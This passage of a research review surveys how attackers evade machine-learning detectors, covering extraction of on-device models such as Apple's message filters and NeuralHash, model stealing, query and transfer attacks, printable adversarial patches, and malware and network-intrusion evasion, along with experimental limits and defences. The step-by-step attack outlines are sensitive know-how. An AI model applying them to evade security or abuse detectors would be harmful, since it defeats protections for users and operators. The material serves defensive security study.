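Manufacturers also install detectors on phones. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and from the system software that Apple distributes publicly. The parameters of 368 of them were readable without decryption. The models include filters that sort text messages into promotional and transactional ones. Most of the others do unrelated work, such as ranking search results or predicting when a battery will finish charging.

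The files were often the same on different products. All 22 models stored in one format were byte-for-byte identical on the iPhone and the iPad. The filter for Indian English was identical too, and the same altered messages produced the same outputs from every copy. Some files also stayed the same across iOS versions. An iPhone X with iOS 16.7 contained six message-filter files, and four were identical to files in iOS 26.1, so someone who had studied those four on the older phone would already have had the iOS 26.1 copies.

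An attacker who has a model's parameters may still lack other parts needed to run it. The test device also contained the threshold for the US English filter, which labels a message promotional if its score reaches 0.85. But none of the files contained the component that converts a message into the model's numerical input. Agyemang and colleagues had to build a replacement, and they treat their attack results for this filter as approximate. The filter for Indian English accepts ordinary text, so they could test it directly. Apple's filters differ by region in both structure and parameters, so an attacker needs the one used in the target's region.

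In 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photos against known images of child sexual abuse. A model called NeuralHash would convert each photo into a short code meant to stay the same after small edits such as resizing. Outsiders extracted the model from Apple's operating system that year, before the detector was in use. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that small changes to an image could give it the same code as a different image, which might cause a false alarm. Other changes gave an image a new code, which might hide it from the detector. Some of these attacks used gradients and some didn't. Apple later dropped the plan, so the experiments show that the model was weak but not how often an attack would have beaten the complete system.

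### Why small detectors are exposed

When a detector runs on a phone or camera, the manufacturer usually installs the same parameters on a whole product line. An attacker can therefore copy the parameters from their own device, and the owner of the device they eventually attack sees none of this. A model's small size doesn't by itself make it easier to steal. Magika is small, for example, but its parameters are public because Google published them.

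An attacker has reason to put in more effort when many devices or apps use the same model. If extracting and converting a model took a month, that would be a lot of work to fool one camera, but a criminal group might reasonably consider it worthwhile if the same model ran on a million cameras or in 81 apps that verify customers' identities. The manufacturer can replace the model in an update, but the identical files in iOS 16.7 and iOS 26.1 suggest that this doesn't always happen quickly.

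### Public base models

An attacker may not need the finished model if its developer started from a public one. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models, which means they continue training them on their own data. Only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. If fine-tuning changes only the last layers, an input that disrupts the earlier layers of the public model can also disrupt the finished one.

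*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which attacks that used knowledge of the base model worked against 38 of 53 Android apps with fine-tuned models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that an earlier version of the attack, tested on ten apps, succeeded more than three times as often as attacks made without that knowledge.

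Both experiments probably overstate what an outsider could do to a detector on a server. The researchers had the app's file, so they could identify the base model by comparing the structure and parameters of the app's model with those of public ones. Without the file, an attacker would have to guess the base model. A few popular models might underlie many products, which would make guessing practical, but the 38 successes don't measure how often a guess would work.

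A version of the product on another platform can also reveal the model. Huang and colleagues describe a study that attacked models in iPhone apps using the same companies' Android apps. Protecting a model on one platform is of limited use if the developer leaves a similar one readable on another.

### Detectors on a server

If the detector runs on the operator's server, an outsider can't copy it from a device. They can still send inputs, but what they learn depends on whether they see a verdict. A website that immediately rejects forbidden images reveals one verdict per upload. A mail service doesn't tell the sender when it moves a message to the spam folder, although a sender with an account on the same service can check that account's spam folder. An intrusion detector may let the traffic continue and alert an analyst, in which case the attacker can't tell whether they evaded detection.

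Attackers learn less from delayed verdicts. If a service closes an account a week after 50 uploads, the owner doesn't know which upload was responsible. Attackers also learn less when a service runs several detectors in a chain, even if the verdict is immediate. If a changed file fools the model but still matches an old malware signature, the service blocks it, and the attacker may conclude that the change failed and discard it.

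The operator can also limit queries, record them and replace the model without telling anyone. These measures make the attacker's search slower and less reliable, but they don't make the model itself more robust. An attacker who already has a good substitute model can avoid most of that search.

### Copying a model through its answers

One way to get a substitute is model stealing. The attacker sends many inputs to the target, records its answers, and trains the substitute on these pairs. They can then design adversarial examples without querying the target again.

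Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed how researchers evaluate attacks that steal a model's behaviour. They found 97 papers on these attacks and examined the 47 that targeted image classifiers. Only a few of the 47 stated their threat model explicitly, and some of those didn't follow it in their experiments. The attackers' data ranged from samples of the same kind as the target's training data to no real data. Some attackers saw only the label, while others saw a probability for every class. As a result, only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other.

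The papers also use three different measures of success:

- *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly.
- *Fidelity* is the share on which the substitute and the target give the same answer.
- *Transferability* is the share of adversarial examples designed on the substitute that also fool the target.

Someone who wants to sell a copy of the model cares about accuracy, but only transferability matters directly for evasion. High fidelity can be especially misleading when the detector looks for rare events. If a mail service blocks one attachment in a thousand, a substitute that lets everything through would agree with it on 99.9% of ordinary attachments but would be useless for designing an attack. The attacker needs many examples that the detector blocks, and submitting each one may put their account at risk.

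The number of queries an attack needs is often a problem too. In the comparison by Grosse and colleagues, the attacks in 26 of 40 model-stealing papers needed more than 1,000 queries, and those in ten of the 26 needed more than 100,000. Only about 17% of respondents described systems that would allow 100,000 queries.

These limits largely disappear if the model runs on the attacker's own phone. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that collected inputs and outputs from ten real apps, trained substitute models on them, and fooled the apps' models in 66.6% of attempts on average. An attacker can therefore still extract information about an encrypted model from its outputs.

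### Products that anyone can buy

The same reasoning applies to a burglar who tests a camera at home or somebody who buys a car, because neither needs the parameters. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on a device practical when the attacker owns it, and much harder when the attacker has to observe or interfere with somebody else's. Their argument is based on how the devices work, so we can't infer from it what share of cameras or cars would reveal enough to be useful.

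The system a burglar tests at home may also differ from the one in the shop. The shop's system might have older software, a different threshold or a second sensor, and the burglar can't easily check. If the camera gives no visible sign when it detects somebody, the burglar may need access to its app or recordings even to test their own copy.

### Who controls the input

Huang and colleagues stress that an exposed model doesn't necessarily make the whole system exploitable, because the attacker also has to get an altered input into it. On a phone, the owner normally decides what to photograph or type, so someone who has extracted the model from a plant-recognition app still has no easy way to alter the pictures other people take with it.

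I think this obstacle is smaller for many detectors than for AI apps in general, because detectors often exist to check material from people the operator doesn't trust. The sender writes the text message that a filter reads, and a fraudster applying for a loan holds the phone that checks for a live face. Both control the input, although the fraudster has to work through a camera. Somebody attacking a car's sign reader, by contrast, has to alter an object by the road, and the driver or another sensor may still prevent the error.

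## Laboratory experiments on image detectors: queries, substitute models and printed patches

An attacker without access to the model can estimate its gradient from the detector's outputs (a query attack) or use the gradient of a substitute model (a transfer attack). If the image reaches the detector through a camera, the attacker also needs a pattern that still works when printed, viewed from a distance and seen in changing light. Researchers have tested query attacks, transfer attacks and printed patterns in the laboratory, nearly always against a single model rather than a whole product.

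### Improving an input one answer at a time

The simplest query attack uses the detector's score:

1. Send the input and note the score.
2. Change something small, such as the brightness of a few pixels, and send the input again.
3. Keep the change if the score fell, and undo it if not.
4. Repeat until the score is below the threshold or the queries run out.

The difference between two scores shows how strongly a change affects the result, which is the information a gradient contains. An attacker who doesn't know the weights of the 100-feature linear detector described earlier can raise one feature at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 queries, including one for the original item, they know the sign of every weight and can make the same changes as someone who has the model. But a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, so practical attacks avoid testing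 each one separately.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called ECLIPSE, which uses two shortcuts. It estimates the gradient at a sample of pixels and spreads each estimate to the neighbouring pixels by blurring. It also uses a second model, on the attacker's own computer, to find the parts of the picture that matter most. The attack aimed to make an image classifier label cats as dogs. The median attack took 8,125 queries, compared with 12,870 without the blurring. Only about 17% to 24% of the systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues would have allowed that many.

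An attacker can try to hide an object from a detector by covering part of the picture with a patch. This means choosing the patch's position and size as well as its colours. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, searched for all three at once, starting with a small patch and enlarging it only when progress stalled. They counted an attack as successful if the score of the most confidently detected type of object fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, a family of fast detectors, and on 59.1% with YOLOS, which has a different architecture. On YOLOv5, the median patch covered 8.3% of the image. The main results table gives a median of 1,079 queries, but the text gives 49. By the table's figures, an attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous patch can use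 far fewer queries. A fixed patch that covered 14.8% of the image needed only 133 and succeeded on 71.1% of images.

Both attacks assume that the target returns scores. Panebianco and colleagues argue that this is realistic because commercial vision services often return them. But Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues write in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) that the small devices they study rarely reveal scores.

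If the detector returns only a yes or no, step 3 stops working. When an item scores 0.4 above the threshold, a change that lowers its score by 0.005 produces the same alarm, and the attacker learns nothing. Attacks that rely on verdicts therefore start from the other side of the threshold. The Boundary Attack begins with an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants, however strange it looks, and moves it toward the image the attacker needs. If the attacker blends the two images and halves the remaining interval with each query, ten queries are enough to find the point where the verdict changes, to within a thousandth of the distance between the images. The blend at that point usually still looks badly distorted, so the attacker has to try many small sideways moves to find a better one.

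Huckelberry and colleagues say such attacks take thousands of queries per image. In earlier experiments that they cite, the Boundary Attack and a similar method reduced a ten-class image classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 6.5% and 13%, respectively. Neither attack had any effect on a model that detects whether a person is present, which Huckelberry and colleagues attribute to the simpler boundary between two classes. However, the reported size of the Boundary Attack's changes to the person images was zero, so the attack may have failed to produce any altered images.

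### Compression, screening and visibility

An altered picture also has to reach the model intact, and the operator may check it for tampering. Panebianco and colleagues compared ECLIPSE with three older query attacks on both points, using 150 images per attack.

The first test was JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. The model's confidence that the picture showed a dog fell by less than 0.3 for 89% of the ECLIPSE images. The paper's conclusion presents this as a success rate, but ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so an image that stops at 0.51 and then loses 0.2 may no longer count as a dog. Only 18.7% of the ECLIPSE images met a stricter standard, a loss of less than 0.05. The figure was 15.3% for an older method called the Square Attack and at most 2% for the other two methods. This fits the warning by Biggio and colleagues that inputs that barely cross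 the threshold are fragile.

For the second test, Panebianco and colleagues trained a classifier to separate altered pictures from originals by their mix of fine and coarse detail. It scored 0.96 against the Square Attack and 0.50 against ECLIPSE, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An operator could still notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account, and each flagged query may have consequences for the attacker.

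Finally, 127 people, probably most of them under 30, rated how altered the pictures looked. They gave ECLIPSE's pictures one of the two lowest ratings ("not altered" or "slightly visible") 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the least visible attack and 9% for the Square Attack. The pictures in this survey had a perturbation budget of 0.05, half the budget used in the other two tests, so the experiment doesn't show that a single picture can fool the model, survive compression and look normal.

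### Using another model's gradient

A transfer attack moves most of the work to the attacker's own computer:

1. Collect data similar to what the target's developer probably used.
2. Train a substitute model on it, or download a public model for the same task.
3. Use the substitute's gradient to alter the input until the substitute gets it wrong, preferably by a wide margin.
4. Present the altered input to the target.

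An attacker who can query the target can use model stealing for step 2. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) did this with snack detectors.

Errors carry over because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to depend on similar features. Suppose the attacker's substitute for the linear detector with 100 features has the correct sign for 80 of the weights. Changing each feature by 0.05 in the direction given by the substitute lowers the target's score by 80 × 0.005 = 0.4 and raises it by 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The net fall of 0.3 isn't enough for an item 0.4 above the threshold, but changes of 0.07 would lower the score by 0.42. The attacker can compensate for a mediocre substitute with larger changes, if the application allows them. If the substitute had the correct sign for only half of the weights, the effects would cancel out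 however large the changes were.

Attacking several substitutes at once helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the attacker has five substitutes, each correct on 80% of the signs, and their mistakes are independent. If the attacker uses the majority sign for each feature, about 94 of the 100 signs are correct. Changes of 0.05 then lower the target's score by 0.44, and the item passes. With neural networks, the attacker can average the substitutes' scores and follow the gradient of the average. Real substitutes share many of their mistakes, particularly if they learned from the same data, so the gain is smaller than in this example.

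Huckelberry and colleagues carried out a transfer attack on a person-detection model built for microcontrollers, the cheap chips in products such as smart doorbells. The model outputs only yes or no. They sent it 50,000 pictures and used the answers to train a substitute model, which agreed with the target about 80% of the time. They estimate that the querying takes between half an hour and 2.2 hours, depending on the chip, so someone who bought the device could finish it in an afternoon.

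The attack had only a modest effect, however, reducing the model's accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4% when Huckelberry and colleagues altered each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The same method reduced a ten-class classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. They also took their 50,000 pictures from the model's own training data and fed digital images directly into the chip in place of the camera's signal, which someone who walks up to a doorbell can't do. They suggest that an attacker could use the substitute model to design a pattern for clothing, but they didn't test one.

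### When data and architecture don't match

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the image services of large technology companies. They didn't know how to train a suitable substitute model because they didn't know the target's training data, its architecture or the share of each class in the data. Their framework, DUMB, covers these three conditions (dataset sources, model architecture and balance). The substitute can either match the target or differ from it on each condition, which gives eight cases.

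The researchers collected pictures from two search engines for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models, using three architectures and four class ratios. They then ran nearly 13,000 tests with seven attack algorithms and six simple edits, such as blurring the image or adding a black square.

The substitute model's architecture mattered most. The algorithms worked best when it matched the target's and almost failed when it didn't. The effect of the data source varied between tasks. The attacks also transferred better on the hardest task, telling men from women, than on bicycles and motorbikes, where the models were almost perfect. In about a quarter of the comparisons, a simple edit beat an algorithm, mostly when the architectures differed. An attacker who can't find out the target's architecture may do as well with a simple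 edit, such as a black square, as with a calculated change.

When a class made up 20% of the training pictures, its members were easy to pass off as the common class, but the reverse was very hard. This favours attackers wherever harmful items are rare in the training data, because they want a harmful item to pass as an ordinary one.

Even in the hardest of the eight cases, the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew exactly which two classes the target distinguished, had thousands of clean, correctly labelled pictures of both, and could deliver the altered picture directly to the model.

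Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the framework to five detectors of artificially altered faces and found that attacks transferred much better than in the 2023 results. Their strongest attack takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit on how much the image may change. It succeeded on 99.6% of images against the model it was designed on and on 89.8% against models with other architectures. A likely reason for the better transfer is that deepfake detectors depend on faint traces in the image, which small changes easily disturb. The transfer rate for one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

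The attack still succeeded 66.7% of the time across architectures on pictures from a second dataset. But all five detectors had learned from the same training data, so this figure doesn't apply to an attacker who has to train a substitute on other data. It also includes every misclassified picture, and the detectors were clearly less accurate on the second dataset even without an attack. When Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on altered pictures made with all five models, the success rate across architectures fell from 89.8% to 14.4%, but on the second dataset it fell only from 66.7% to 54.1%.

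### Designing a pattern for print

A burglar can't choose the exact angle, distance and lighting at which a camera sees their clothes. Researchers therefore optimise a printed patch for its average effect over many simulated views:

minimise average of g(T(x, p)) + a·R(p) + b·C(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a photograph of a person, and T pastes the pattern onto the person at a random angle, size and brightness. The detector's score for the result is g. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras blur, and C penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The numbers a and b weight the two penalties.

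The software starts with random colours, pastes them into a batch of photographs, and calculates how the average score would change if each point of the pattern changed slightly. It then adjusts the pattern and repeats the process hundreds of times with new random views. A pattern that works from only one position gets a poor average, so the process favours patterns that work from many. However, it optimises the pattern only for the range of conditions it simulates. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, varied the angle by up to 20 degrees and the brightness by up to 10%, but a dark shop can differ in brightness from a daytime photograph by far more than that.

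Distance is a particular problem because a camera far from the patch merges neighbouring dots into their average colour. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) therefore built patches from larger areas of uniform colour and let the software adjust their shapes as well as their colours. They designed the patches with full access to YOLOv2, an older detector. They measured average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false detections, and set it to 100 for pictures without a patch. A patch of random colours lowered the score to 92, an earlier design to 25 and their best patch to 16.

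These tests were digital. In the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. The screen let them compare patches under identical conditions, but it also made the attack easier, because printing did not degrade the patches and folds in clothing did not distort them. Even so, the effect generally weakened with distance and varied erratically. In trials with real people, the patches failed in most cases where the person turned or moved to a different part of the picture.

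An outsider would also need the patch to work on a detector other than the one used to design it. Bagley and colleagues tested this with physical patches and write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, their patches did transfer to other detectors, with widely varying success. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports extremely low detection scores when the target detector has the same architecture as the one used to design the patch, such as 6.95% for YOLOv9.

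### Patches on car roofs

A car roof is flat and an overhead camera sees it from a fairly constant angle, so a printed pattern should work better there than on clothing. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested this with a fixed camera above a side street. The defender took a car detector pretrained on public aerial images and fine-tuned it on 780 images from the site. Wang and colleagues considered two attackers. A transfer attacker had the pretrained detector and, by assumption, the same training images as the defender. A defence-aware attacker also had the finished model and knew how the defender had protected it.

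They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own defence, ARMOR, which trains the detector on images with the background blacked out and patches of random colours on the cars, then adds the original images back in. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars. A detection usually requires a confidence of at least 0.50.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
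| Transfer attacker, digital patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Defence-aware attacker, digital patch | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Transfer attacker, printed patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness the detector inherited from the pretrained model. This matters because nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tune third-party models. Printing made almost no difference here, unlike in the physical transfer tests on people. ARMOR helped a lot, but the strongest of several modified attacks later lowered its average to 0.48.

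The average was below 0.50, but the standard deviation with the printed patch and ordinary fine-tuning was 0.37, so the detector was still confident about some cars. The assumption about the training images is also hard to meet, because an attacker who filmed the same street might not get the same view.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found much weaker effects on vehicles seen from almost directly above. They limited the pattern to colours they had measured on an actual printer, to the size of a flat panel, and to details visible from the air. At one resolution, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. They designed the decals with full access to two models and also tested them on others. They compared each decal with a control of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle can hide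 it even without a special pattern. The success rate against detectors was never more than 2.6 percentage points above the control's.

In their physical test, Shrestha and colleagues found no evidence that the printed decals worked. They could exclude a success rate above 13.3%, but not the 12.1% that their simulation had predicted. This result may be compatible with ARMOR's, because Wang and colleagues gave the attacker images from the camera under attack and a close relative of the target model. They also tested patches of random colours, which left the confidence of most of the fine-tuned models at roughly 0.78 to 0.90, so most of the effect in their experiment came from the pattern.

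### Small and compressed models

Detectors on cameras and phones have to be small, so it matters whether small models are easier to fool. Bagley and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested the same patches on five sizes of YOLOv5. The table shows average precision in digital images, and lower precision means a more successful attack.

| YOLOv5 version | Random colours | Patch designed on YOLOv2 |
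|---|---|---|
| n (smallest) | 91.9 | 27.5 |
| s | 93.8 | 37.7 |
| m | 96.7 | 62.4 |
| l | 86.5 | 67.7 |
| x (largest) | 88.4 | 78.3 |

The designed patch worked much better on the small versions. The random patch showed no such trend, so the small versions weren't simply worse at finding partly covered people. But this result comes from one family of detectors, attacked with a patch from one older model.

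Other experiments don't show a consistent effect of size. Of the three architectures Alecci and colleagues tested, the largest was the easiest to fool with examples from the other two. Wang and colleagues tested a detector with 3 million parameters against a patch designed on YOLOv3, which has more than 60 million. The small detector's confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. But it had started much closer to the threshold, so a slightly stronger attack might have pushed it below.

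Liang and colleagues compared eleven models. They had full access to each model, designed a separate patch for it and pasted the patch into photographs. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square, to exclude cases where covering the person was enough to hide them. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of these pictures with YOLO11s, which has 9.5 million parameters, and on 9.2% with MiniCPM-V 4.6, which has 1.3 billion and can follow written instructions about a picture. But two other models that can follow such instructions, each with 2.1 billion parameters, had rates of 57.7% and 20.1%, so the choice of model matters more than its size. Liang and colleagues didn't print any patches or run the models on cameras or other small devices.

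This comparison also depends on what counts as success. YOLO11s usually stopped reporting the person. Qwen3-VL-2B, the model with the 20.1% rate, always reported a person but put the box in the wrong place. That could mislead a robot that has to steer around people, but an intruder would still set off an alarm that reacts to a person anywhere in the picture.

Developers often compress a model as well, by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. This rounding can cancel the effect of a small change to the input, so the score stays the same and the attacker learns nothing from the query. In the earlier experiments that Huckelberry and colleagues cite, one version of the Square Attack lowered a ten-class classifier's accuracy by 82.2 percentage points when the model was uncompressed, but by only 5.2 points when it was compressed.

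Transfer attacks avoid the problem because the attacker calculates the gradient on an uncompressed substitute. Huckelberry and colleagues' own attack left the compressed classifier 38.0% accurate and the uncompressed one 40.2% accurate. These figures suggest that the attack works about equally well on both, although they describe it as specific to compressed hardware. Compression makes adversarial examples harder to find through queries but doesn't remove the errors that the attacker exploits.

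Patches also seem to work against compressed models. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that they fooled image classifiers at several levels of compression. A patch designed on a small network, ResNet-20, also fooled the larger ResNet-56 in 84% of attempts and VGG-19, which has a different architecture, in 79%. The patch transferred between architectures far better than Alecci and colleagues found, perhaps because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

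## Laboratory experiments on malware and network intrusion detectors

An adversarial patch can set the pixels it covers to any colour, but altered malware still has to run and altered network traffic still has to carry out the attack. Researchers who want the altered version to work therefore usually add harmless content or rearrange code.

### Four attackers against a layered malware detector

Antivirus companies keep the structure of their products secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, therefore built their own detector, OBELISK, following what vendors have published about theirs. It has three layers:

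1. A list of 236 signatures catches known malware, and a second list clears known Windows files.
2. A static model examines the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malicious.
3. A dynamic model examines a log of what the program does in an emulator, which is software that imitates a Windows computer.

The researchers altered 700 malicious programs by inserting data from harmless programs or adding up to 1.5 kilobytes at the end. The added data never runs, so the malware keeps working. A search algorithm tried up to 500 versions of each program on the attacker's own computer, without querying OBELISK. The four attackers could make the same kinds of change but had different knowledge:

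| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker designs the files on | Stopped by the signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None (transfer only) | A public malware model | About 75% |
| Signatures | The public model and OBELISK's signatures | About 25% |
| Static model | OBELISK's static model | About 75% |
| Signatures and static model | Both of OBELISK's first two layers | About 25% |

The percentages are for the version of OBELISK with the most thorough checks. Ponte and colleagues also measured the share of files that fooled both the model used to design them and the complete system. This share rose from the first row to the last, as the attacker's knowledge increased.

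The third attacker had an exact copy of the static model but still lost about three quarters of the files to the signatures, an older and much simpler technique. The attacker's own changes probably caused much of that loss. The signatures recognised only about three in ten malicious programs before any changes, since they correctly classified about 13% of all unaltered test files and just under half of those files were malicious. Data from some of the harmless programs also matched signatures, so an attacker who didn't have the signature list could get a file detected by using that data to disguise it.

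Ponte and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to get the signatures, because vendors often store them on the customer's computer. Some vendors store a static model there too and run the dynamic analysis on their own servers. The fourth attacker is therefore less far-fetched than the usual white-box attacker, although extracting the signatures and the static model from a commercial product may be much harder than reading them from one's own code.

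The most thorough version of OBELISK needs at least four seconds per file on average, because its emulator runs every file that the static model considers harmless. Faster versions skip this step if the static model is confident enough. In the most extreme one, a file passes immediately if its estimated probability of being malicious is 3.7% or less. This version was among the fastest and still caught about 96% of ordinary malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. But an attacker who gets past the signatures and lowers the estimate to 3.7% or less evades the whole system. This version's dynamic model was trained on only 3,373 logs, compared with 67,611 in the thorough version, and stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it.

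Ponte and colleagues never attacked the dynamic model or used the complete system's output to improve a file, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But their results may also overstate the threat, because they counted an attack as successful if any of several altered versions of a program got through. A real attacker would have to send them all or guess which one works.

### An attack on features and an attack on working files

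Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried two very different attacks on AdvDA, a detector designed for malware that changes over time. Each month AdvDA learns from 500 recent labelled files together with older ones, because 27% to 50% of the malware families in a given month were absent the month before. Most tests of adversarial examples assume that the data stay the same, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026).

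AdvDA converts a program into an image and classifies the image. The white-box attacker has the whole model and uses its gradient to change every pixel slightly. This attack succeeded 100% of the time, but it does not ensure that any working program would produce the altered image.

The black-box attacker uses MalGuise, which reroutes some of a program's internal calls through added code that has no effect, then checks how the detector's score changes. With the settings in this experiment, it could explore about 240 changes per program. It succeeded with only 13% of the malware on average, even though the attacker could see the score, which few products would reveal.

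The low rate is partly due to AdvDA, since the same MalGuise attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older detector that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network smooths out small, local changes. They attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector in their study had caught, which left 54 files in one test. These were the most obvious cases, so the attack might work better on malware that scores closer to the detection threshold.

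Li and colleagues then trained AdvDA on examples of each attack:

| Training | Success of the feature attack | Success of the working-file attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 13% |
| On altered features | As low as 3.2% | No consistent improvement |
| On altered programs | 100% | 3% to 5% |

Defending against one attack did not help against the other, so a developer who trains a detector against the standard laboratory attack may gain no protection against someone who alters real files. AdvDA failed every time under a norm budget but stopped 87% of the attacks that used working files. This result weakens the argument by Carlini and colleagues that a model that fails under a norm budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

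Training on altered programs was practical when Li and colleagues altered only the recent malware. Each monthly update then took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24, and the detector caught nearly as much ordinary malware as before. When they altered the older malware too, an update took 18.4 hours and detection of ordinary malware fell by 32 to 44 percentage points. The success rate of MalGuise fell only from about 5% to 3%.

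### What an attacker controls on a network

A network intrusion detector checks traffic for signs of an attack, such as a computer guessing passwords. Many detectors use only a summary of each connection, called a flow, because encryption hides the contents. A flow records, for example, how long the connection lasted and how many packets and bytes went in each direction. In the usual scenario, the attacker already controls one computer in the network and wants to reach others without raising an alarm.

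elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that adversarial examples are a poor way to do this. They first made the argument in 2023 and have since revised the paper. One reason is that the attacker controls only some of the features. The size and timing of replies depend on the computer that sends them. A yes-or-no flag can only switch to its other value, and many protocol numbers have no meaning. The attacker could change the destination address, but the attack would then go to the wrong machine.

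The features also depend on one another. Suppose a connection contains ten outgoing packets of 100 bytes each, and the attacker adds 200 bytes to one of them to increase the total. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 bytes, but so do the mean packet size, from 100 to 120, the maximum, from 100 to 300, and the standard deviation, from 0 to 60. If the detector treats uneven packet sizes as suspicious, the change may raise the score. Pierazzi and colleagues described such side-effect features for malware. An attacker who sets the features directly, as in most of the literature, can choose a combination that no real connection could produce.

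Outsiders also rarely see the detector's verdict, because the alarm goes to the security staff. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe three exceptions. The detector may block traffic automatically, so the attacker can see which connections fail. The attacker may have broken into the detector's logs or control screen. Or, if they know which product the target uses and can reproduce its settings, they may buy a copy and test it on their own network. In the first case, each test sends suspicious traffic through the target's network, so a cautious attacker might need days or weeks to run the tests without drawing attention.

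Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers had neither the training data nor a readable copy of the model, but they could open as many test pages as they liked and see which ones triggered a warning. They worked out the type of model and its most important features, and lowered the score of a phishing page from 0.99 to 0.45. This was possible because the filter ran on the user's computer, whereas an organisation's intrusion detector normally runs on a protected machine that the attacker can't reach.

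### Retraining as an obstacle

An attacker who gets a copy of the model may find that it is soon out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three detectors built from a public dataset of network traffic: a support vector machine (here a linear classifier) and two kinds of neural network. They retrained each detector daily on a mixture of old and new traffic, without any adversarial examples. To simulate the attacker, they used the gradient of the first day's model to alter traffic features, then tried these attacks on that model and on the next two days' models.

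All three detectors recovered to more than 90% accuracy after one day. But accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and the researchers altered harmless traffic too. For evasion, the share of malicious traffic that the detector still catches is more informative. The table shows it for the strongest of the standard attacks, which takes many small steps along the gradient:

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
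|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

The support vector machine went from missing all the malicious traffic to catching all of it. The fully connected network still missed 10% to 14% of it, which could be enough for an intruder who can make many attempts. The attack on the convolutional network mostly caused false alarms, even on the first day, and relatively little malicious traffic got through.

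Retraining is a real obstacle to an attacker who relies on one old copy, but probably a smaller one than the accuracy figures suggest, because the attacker in this experiment did nothing to compensate. An old copy is in effect a substitute model, and an attacker could design traffic against several versions at once or aim further below the threshold. A product that handles similar traffic every day might also change less between updates than these detectors did, and some developers don't update often, as the unchanged message filters in iOS suggest.

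The same two researchers take the same view of practicality in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), so the paper isn't independent support. They write that real attackers don't have the model's gradient and can't query the detector, and that defences with high overhead therefore bring little benefit against gradient attacks. They looked for a design that resists such attacks without adding overhead. In about 2,200 experiments, attacks succeeded more often against networks with more layers, and generally more often when there were more features. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features kept the success rate below 30% under the largest changes they compared. The rate exceeded 50% for deeper networks with all 123 features, even when those networks had been trained on adversarial examples.

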